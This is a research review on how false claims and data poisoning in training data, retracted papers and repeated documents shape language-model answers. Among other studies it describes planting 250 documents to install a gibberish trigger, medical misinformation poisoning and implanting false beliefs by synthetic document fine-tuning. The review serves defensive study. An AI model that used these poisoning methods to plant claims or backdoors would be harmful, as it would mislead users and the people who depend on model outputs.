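The experiments differ from the medical literature in important ways, though. A model can use a false rule about brackets to answer problems it has never seen, but it has to memorize a claim about one supplement. Medical claims also appear alongside much other text on physiology and similar products, which can make them more or less probable. And the arithmetic problems have no authors, journals or funders, so a model can't learn from them that some sources are better than others. Krestnikov makes no claims about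 commercial models, but the experiments make it hard to argue that next-token training will reliably filter out a false claim just because it is false.

### False claims added to a trained model

Developers often update an existing model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. A false claim in that text then competes with what the model learned earlier. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied this in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 52 well-established facts. Each fact was paired with a plausible false alternative. For example, the fact that the cheetah is the fastest animal was paired with the claim that the tiger is. The texts presented either the fact or the false claim in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media or academic papers.

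When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and when all or nearly all were false, they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Typically a quarter to a third of responses were ambiguous, and this share changed little. Using the middle of each range and leaving out the ambiguous responses, the false answer made up about 10% of clear answers when 10% of the texts were false, and about 43% when half were. These rough figures are close to what the frequency formula predicts, even though the models had learned the true answers before the experiment began.

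A model would keep giving the true answer through a long stretch of training and then switch quite suddenly. When every text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if long exposure always protected a fact. When the researchers asked their questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of the loss came from confusion than in English.

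Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their new answers. Early in training, the models produced fluent false explanations, such as that helium has four protons. Later they kept the false answers, but their explanations turned into repetitive loops. Their scores on a common-sense test also fell sharply. The training text consisted only of passages about the chosen facts, a far higher concentration than a group of bad papers could achieve in a normal update. Some of the effects probably come from damage to the model as a whole.

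In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained pairs of models on matching texts, one with true capital cities and one with false ones. After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models of up to 48 billion parameters gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. Then, in a guessing game, a program asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and used the answers to pick one of eight cards. With the falsely trained models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained ones.

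Part of the difference comes from the rules of the game, which can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the difference also appeared in individual questions. On one question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. A direct question about a claim can therefore overstate how much the claim affects a model's other answers.

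It can also understate the effect. After 500 false statements, the same small model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases, where each case was one country in one training run. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the false training had switched the model from the correct capital to the false one. The true capital's lead in these cases was so small that slightly different questions could lead the model to choose the false one.

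Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers mixed 100 passages based on the posts into ordinary text, making up 1.76% of the total, and trained a model on the mixture. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

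In 15 of 36 answers, the model said there had been arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. The answers often left out the number 183 but kept the story of the arrests, and misleading wording produced the story even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. The experiment was small, and the count varied from two to eight of 12 answers between training runs, but it suggests that checking whether a model repeats a sponsor's figures could miss whether it repeats the sponsor's interpretation of them.

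### Small shares of a large corpus

Forty papers, or even thousands, would be a tiny part of the text that a commercial model trains on. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such small amounts can matter by replacing 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to the vaccine figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles increased harmful content by 4.8%.

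That is a modest increase, but larger than one would expect from articles that made up 0.001% of the dataset. Most of the dataset has nothing to do with vaccines. The frequency calculation compares only passages that could lead to the same claim, and the false articles must have been a much larger share of those.

The affected models did as well as unaffected ones on the standard tests for medical language models. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu's model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than its truthful counterpart on a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who relies on broad tests would probably not notice that a model had learned a few false claims.

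Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead. Their program compares the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these figures imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm.

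This kind of screen is useful when medicine has a settled answer. An invented disease such as bixonimania would have no entry in the graph. For the blood-pressure supplement, the result would depend on which papers the graph's builders used. If they took the relationship from the 40 weak papers, the screen would pass the false claim and might flag the true one.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to affect models of every size, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

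Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to train models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. The study did not try to change a model's answer to a factual question, let alone one on which other documents disagreed, so it does not show that 250 bad papers can change what any model says about a medical question.

The frequency formula helps explain why the amount of ordinary text mattered so little. If the trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, it is followed by gibberish 250 times and never by anything else, so gibberish is the best prediction after that phrase however much other text the model reads. The formula doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, since it describes only the prediction that training moves towards, not how fast training gets there.

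If 250 documents assert a claim and 100 deny it, the formula gives the claim 71%. A dataset 20 times as large might contain 2,000 denials, and the same 250 documents would then give the claim only 11%. The near-constant number is therefore a better guide to claims nobody else has written about than to claims with an established literature. Further training can weaken even a planted trigger. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

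### How deep an implanted claim goes

A model may repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but ignore it everywhere else, as often happened in the guessing game. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for something closer to belief. It measured whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether the claim resembles real knowledge in the model's internal activity. The main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

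Researchers implanted 24 false claims of varying plausibility, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. Some were invented news, such as a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

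Most of the claims affected the model's answers well beyond direct questions about them. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, advice on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. In such tests, models usually gave answers consistent with the claims implanted in them.

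The plausible claims also survived direct challenges. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, which made only a small difference. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out contradictions, but the fine-tuned models mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. When the researchers instead only told a model in its instructions that a claim was true, it used the claim but often gave it up under pressure.

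Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in a 32-billion-parameter model designed to reason before answering, and asked it to consider contradictions and the reliability of its knowledge. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on its answers. In one case the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. For the supplement, this suggests that telling a model to think critically will not make up for training on misleading literature.

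Belief in the least plausible claims was more fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a claim before fine-tuning explained about 60% of the variation between claims in how well training instilled belief, on most tests. It is quite plausible that a food supplement lowers blood pressure, so a model's basic knowledge would give it little protection against a false claim of this kind.

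Tests of the models' internal activity gave mixed results. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to distinguish true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside a model. Ordinary probes generally classified all but the least plausible implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These detected most of the false claims, but missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before. Detection doesn't prove that a model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have responded to that difference.

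Implanting a claim took far more text than planting a trigger. The models usually began to favour the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more. The 40 papers fall short of that range, but they might still be enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning has to overcome what a finished model has already learned, while pretraining data may contain almost nothing else on an obscure supplement. The 40 papers may also be the source of thousands of news reports, advertisements and blog posts.

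With the amount of training held constant, a much smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as the full set for the more plausible claims. For one of the least plausible, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%. When the documents came from a wider range of prompts, models were no more likely to repeat a claim if asked about it directly, but they used it more in related reasoning. Forty papers that present one dataset in different ways might therefore influence a model more than 40 near-copies, although they contain no more evidence.

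Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report more recent figures on the number of documents per claim in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, from a different kind of experiment. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim placed in its instructions as its own knowledge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false claims, with a statement of the claim before each document, and then tested it on 80 other false claims. Their belief rate counts answers that fit the claim and don't mention the instructions as its source.

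| Training documents per claim | Belief rate on claims not in the training |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 32% |

Going from 100 to 500 documents per claim added only four percentage points. Increasing the number of claims had a much larger effect. In a separate series with 100 documents per claim, the belief rate on simple questions was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. These results are for claims the model had not trained on, so they show how far a general habit of accepting statements spread. They can't be used to estimate how strongly a model would believe a particular claim after reading 40 papers about it.

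Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a claim's apparent source mattered. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, believable but fictional, or absent, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is uncertain. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that models can learn to trust more reliable sources. Their own documents gave a model little opportunity to do so, because they all agreed regardless of the names in them. The 43 papers on the supplement do disagree, and a model could in principle learn from the rest of its training text that university hospitals are right more often than manufacturers.

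## Warnings, corrections and retractions in training data

A retraction notice is a much clearer signal than the name of a hospital or manufacturer. When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the text online, marks the title as retracted and publishes a notice with the reasons. A model that trains on such a page is exposed to the false claim and the warning together, but experiments with invented claims suggest it will mostly learn the claim.

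### Documents with warnings attached

In some of their fine-tuning experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. One version stated that the document was meant to make language models believe something false, and a longer one also identified the false parts. The disclaimers weakened belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous line announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better. The models could understand the disclaimers, since they identified the contents as false when the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

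Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried much longer warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences at the start and end of each document, warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim. Some of the questions were meant to detect models that merely repeated the claim.

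Before fine-tuning, the average belief rate was 2.5%. It rose to 92.4% after training on the documents without warnings, and to 88.6% after training on the same documents with warnings. The warnings removed only about 4% of the effect of training. Adding reminders immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little further difference. But when the documents and their warnings were in the original model's prompt instead of its training data, its belief rate was only 15.3%.

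Other kinds of label failed too. Mayne and colleagues marked some documents as fiction and added notes to others that gave the claim a 3% probability of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to over 97% with each of these labels. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 also learned claims despite the warnings.

Corrections that also explained what had really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more. With these added, the belief rate was 39.9%, and it was highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial inside the sentence almost eliminated the effect. After training on new documents with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this when asked an open question, but still tended to write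 "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. When the researchers stopped training it to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

A retracted paper has the less effective kind of warning. The notice is above the text or on another page, while the abstract still contains the sentence "the supplement lowers blood pressure".

### Why the warnings have so little effect

A model that trains on a document containing a false claim and warnings about it has to predict both the warnings and the claim. It can do this in at least two ways. It can treat the claim as true everywhere, or it can learn that documents with such warnings go on to make the claim. Only the second would keep the claim out of its answers to users, whose questions contain no warning.

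Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the second way, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on documents full of warnings and on answers to 150 questions, where each answer denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the claim and still predicted the documents well. Its average penalty on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the 150 answers, so the penalty favored neither solution. But when they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly.

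They conclude that models are biased towards representing such claims as true, and that solutions that represent them as false are unstable. They call this explanation partial because they don't know where the bias comes from.

Slocum and colleagues did find one way to prevent belief. They fine-tuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction listing false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed them. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Another reason may be that the instruction already contained the false facts, so the model could predict the rest of the conversation without storing them. An informal experiment by Mayne and colleagues fits this second explanation. They put a paragraph describing a claim in the user's message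 and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim at all.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, readers of the paper objected that if models ignored every label in pretraining, they should treat Harry Potter as a real person. Fine-tuning on one claim is very concentrated, whereas pretraining mixes the claim with text on everything else. During pretraining, a model that had learned that Sheeran won the race would be penalized whenever it trained on an ordinary report of the Olympics, which would push it to keep the claim separate. Fine-tuning experiments also often use a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) and change only a small set of added parameters.

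The researchers agreed that lowering the learning rate or spreading the documents out over pretraining could change the result. They had varied the number of added parameters and found the effect stable, but had not run a full pretraining experiment. They pointed out that a great many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films, so models may have learned that he is fictional from those and not from any label on the novels. One researcher also recalled an experiment in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the least plausible claims, belief was near zero by the end.

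Another of their observations suggests that a familiar fictional setting helps a model dismiss a false claim more than a warning label does. They trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often brought up the earthquake and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents never seemed to make this much more common. A model has no similar film or novel to connect with a fabricated drug trial.

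The paper suggests that models may have seen too few labelled documents to learn what the labels mean. Models might learn this from pretraining on many false claims, if each claim appeared in some labelled documents and in others that plainly call it false. A small test of this idea gave mixed or negative results.

The objection is a good reason not to expect pretraining to produce an 88.6% belief rate. But it is weakest for obscure claims, like the one about the supplement, because a model may read little else on the subject.

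The authors had also looked briefly at real retracted papers. In what one of them called rough early experiments, a model sometimes gave a retracted paper's finding when asked about the topic, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the study itself. This would be expected if models learned the notice and the finding as separate facts. The author gave no counts and noted that a model may also have trained on copies of a paper from before its retraction.

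### Tests on retracted papers

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found about 12,200, including almost half of those in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of 145 of the papers found, the collection didn't mention the retraction. Most retracted papers in peS2o therefore carry no warning, although a model's training data may include one from elsewhere on the web. An AI model did nearly all the checking for this study, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool.

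Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models can identify retracted papers without searching the web. He gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online, and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. All three models identified the same 14 papers, compared with less than one expected by chance, so they had learned something about retractions. But the reasons they gave were often wrong.

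On papers from eight journals, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction in almost 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. They were therefore not calling everything retracted, which could earn a high score on such a test. Three papers in that set turned out to have the word "RETRACTED" in their titles, and the models detected it in eight of nine attempts when given the full text.

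An earlier study tested whether a chatbot would take retractions into account without being asked about them. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or disputed. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% called it false. One of the claims, from a paper retracted in 2012, was about a supposed early species of cheetah known only from a forged fossil.

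Some of the 61 claims may be true, since a retraction does not prove a finding false. The chatbot questioned five of the claims in all ten answers, and three of those concerned ivermectin, face masks or vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model may have learned to doubt them from the many documents that directly dispute popular claims on these subjects. Thelwall and colleagues mention another possibility, that OpenAI added safeguards for major public health issues.

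Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked chatbots to name the study that had reached a particular conclusion, using 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and failed to mention the retraction in 28 of them (38%). Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and failed to mention it in 37 (54%). DeepSeek-V3 used only one, mainly because it invented references in 82 answers. Since the chatbots had been asked to identify these studies, their mistake was leaving out the warning, not naming a retracted paper.

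Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, the anaesthesiologist whose starch trials were discredited, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts. The difference suggests that the chatbots' answers were based partly on his reputation.

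AI research assistants that search a database of papers could check whether each paper has been retracted, but in mid-2025 many did not. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning any retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a repeat of the test two months later it cited only five.

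In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited ever and five retracted recently. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

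| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in an overview or list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that their databases may not keep up with retractions, though the test could not establish the cause. The low counts in the last column are not entirely due to good judgement, because a tool that failed to find a paper got the same credit as one that found it and excluded it. These results apply to systems from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement in Consensus shows how quickly a product can change.

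### Removing, labelling and correcting

Developers who know that a paper is bad can remove it from the training data, label it, or add texts that state the correct finding. Suppose journals retract ten of the 40 weak papers on the supplement. The earlier frequency formula gives the false claim an initial probability of 40/43, or 93%. Removing the ten papers lowers it only to 30/33, or 91%. Labelling them would lower it even less if labels work as badly in pretraining as in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. Replacing them with ten texts stating that the supplement has no effect would lower it to 30/43, or 70%.

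The formula makes removal look weak because it assumes that developers remove only some of the bad papers. If they removed all 40, only the three sound trials would remain. But retractions identify few bad papers. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that Retraction Watch's database lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, and that journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year. Anton Sokolov, the researcher it quotes, says this measures cleanup, not how much bad research remains. Journals might never retract the 40 papers if the studies were real but weak. Removing a paper also leaves behind the news reports and later articles that repeat it, and the model loses a chance to learn that the paper was retracted.

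A developer can add correct texts only if someone knows the correct finding. For the supplement, three sound trials provide it. Often there is only a retraction, and the reason for it may have nothing to do with the result. Of the retraction notices for papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, 27% cited errors or unreliable results, 7% cited falsified or fabricated data, and others cited plagiarism or duplicate publication. When there is only a retraction, a developer could truthfully add that the paper is no longer evidence for the claim, but not that the claim is false. Mayne and colleagues' experiments don't show whether such a statement would work as well as a plain denial.

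The amount of correct text also matters. In the earlier calculation, bringing the false claim down to 9% took 400 passages. These passages work by repetition and add no evidence beyond the three trials, so a sponsor could promote the false claim in the same way.

A model that has already trained on false claims is harder to repair. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capital cities and trained them further on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. The models did not recover, and in one set of runs the number of answers with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals worked much better for direct questions, where the models then preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time.

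But with these corrected models, the program still picked the right card in the eight-card guessing game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It picked the right card 88.4% of the time with models that received the same correction but had never trained on the false capitals. In these experiments, false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training. When the false statements were instead added alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The supplement is closer to the second case, because the three sound trials were in the data from the start.

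Labels are much more useful in the prompt than in training data. For each of 59 official corrections to European Union law, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as original or corrected, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. This test was easy because the labels practically gave the answer, but training on equally explicit warnings had hardly helped the models in *Negation Neglect*.

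A correction in the prompt doesn't completely cancel the original statement. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports tests with short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement made the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" about 1.8 to 10 times higher than in a text where Thursday was the day of a different event. The models could still favour Monday, but less strongly than if the text had never mentioned a Thursday meeting.

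For a chatbot that retrieves papers, the simplest safeguard is to check each one against a retraction database before the model reads it. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude retracted papers or clearly flag them. They prefer flagging for general chatbots, whose users may have good reasons to ask about a retracted study. The check can miss retracted papers because publishers mark retractions in different ways and old copies remain on other sites. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that users can also bypass the check by uploading a PDF of a retracted paper. If they downloaded it before the retraction, the file won't contain a retraction notice.

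## Repetition and source quality when a model reads documents

A retraction check would probably flag none of the 40 weak papers on the supplement, so a chatbot that retrieves them along with the three sound trials has to weigh the two groups itself.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and checks it by buying a second copy of the same newspaper. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds a variation in which he buys two newspapers that both took the story from one wire service. These two newspapers are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers that each did their own reporting.

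In the supplement example, a paper that appears on ten websites gives a search engine more copies, and ten papers by different authors on the same dataset give it more sources. Only a trial by a separate team with new patients adds independent evidence. A model shows a *repetition effect* if extra copies alone move its answer towards a claim.

### Repeated tables and trusted sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters handle sources that disagree. They used invented people, buildings and companies, so the models could not already know the answers. Each prompt showed two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked which version was right, A or B. The models saw each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders.

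The researchers recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then again with an invented source above each table. If A's probability rises from 50% to 58% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 8 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers also had an advantage. The sources were only names in a prompt. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement, even when nothing confirms the attribution. A sponsor could exploit this by giving its research group an official-sounding name.

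Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media users in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6 | Government |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 | Social media |

Showing the table again had a large effect, while naming a second user added only about 4 to 6 points, even though only the second user could be evidence. In most cases, repeating a table with no source also overcame the earlier preference for a sourced table. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) similarly reports that repeated assertions can put as much pressure on a model as several distinct speakers.

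Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original preference for the government table.

Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, and trained another copy to match its answers. The training penalty was

*L* = 0.2 *D*(*f*(*U*), *g*(*U*)) + 0.8 *D*(*f*(*U*), *g*(*R*)),

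where *f* is the frozen model, *g* is the model in training, *U* is a prompt that shows each table once, and *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The larger term penalizes the new model if a repeated table changes its answer, and the smaller one preserves its original preferences between sources.

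The model was trained on 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and individuals, then tested on tables attributed to government agencies and social media users. With a prompt to consider credibility, the repetition effect between a government source and no source fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model kept 72.5% of it. Between government and social media sources, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

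This shows that training can reduce a repetition effect without making a model indifferent to sources. However, the repeated tables were identical, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a program could have deleted the duplicates without any training. Papers that describe the same dataset in different words are harder to handle. All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even though the prompt gave too little information to settle the question.

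### Paraphrases and distinct documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how repetition in different words affects models. The paper introduces GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages that each support one of the answers. The passages came without web addresses or dates, so the models could judge a source only by its text.

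In one experiment with 200 questions, the models read passages that all contradicted the answer they had given without documents. The passages were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Answers changed: distinct | Answers changed: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
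| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers, but distinct documents changed answers sooner on average. Both can be true because the last two columns average only over answers that changed. Suppose distinct documents change 65 of 100 answers after an average of 1.4 documents, and paraphrases change the same 65 equally quickly, plus ten more that take six documents each. The average for paraphrases is then (65 × 1.4 + 10 × 6)/75, or about 2.0. The higher average therefore does not prove that paraphrases are less persuasive.

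Llama's results did show a real crossover: distinct documents had more effect after one or two, and paraphrases had more effect later. But a single document involves no repetition, so any difference after one document must come from which document was chosen or how it was worded. Paraphrases may also have had more chances to change an answer, because the questions averaged only four or five documents on each side, while another model could write as many paraphrases as the experiment needed.

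A test more relevant to the supplement began with one passage on each side. The models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and paraphrases lost their influence faster. Distinct documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though this was not consistent in the smaller models. Having the three sound trials in the context might therefore protect a model somewhat against 40 versions of one dataset.

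When the models read all the documents on a question, their answers matched the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time. These rates include answers that already matched before the models read the documents. Llama's answers matched the majority on 69% of questions, but it changed its answer on only about 12%, so its answers must already have matched on at least 57%.

Naphade also asked Llama which document, if removed, would change its answer most, then removed each one in turn to check. Llama named the right document for 26% of questions. Guessing would give roughly 11%, with about nine documents per question, so Llama did better than chance but was usually wrong about which document had influenced it most. A user who asks a chatbot which studies its answer depends on may get a misleading reply.

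Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the models had answered before they reasoned, so this is little evidence about models that reason first.

### Recognising good evidence and using it

A model may correctly identify the more reliable source without giving its claim more weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tested this in 13 models using 500 invented disputes. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it supported. They then swapped the records to see whether the model supported a different claim.

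Another test compared the effects of repeating a report, having a second speaker pass on the same report, and having the second speaker give an independent observation. The table shows each effect for five of the models, as the change in their choices in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Repeating a report | Adding a speaker | Adding separate evidence |
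|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All five models could almost always identify the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice because of it. Zhang and colleagues do not count either choice as correct, since nothing in the scenario settles the dispute. If the records are the only relevant difference, though, Bayes' rule favours the source with the better record, whose reports have a likelihood ratio of 7 against the other source's 1. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal was correct.

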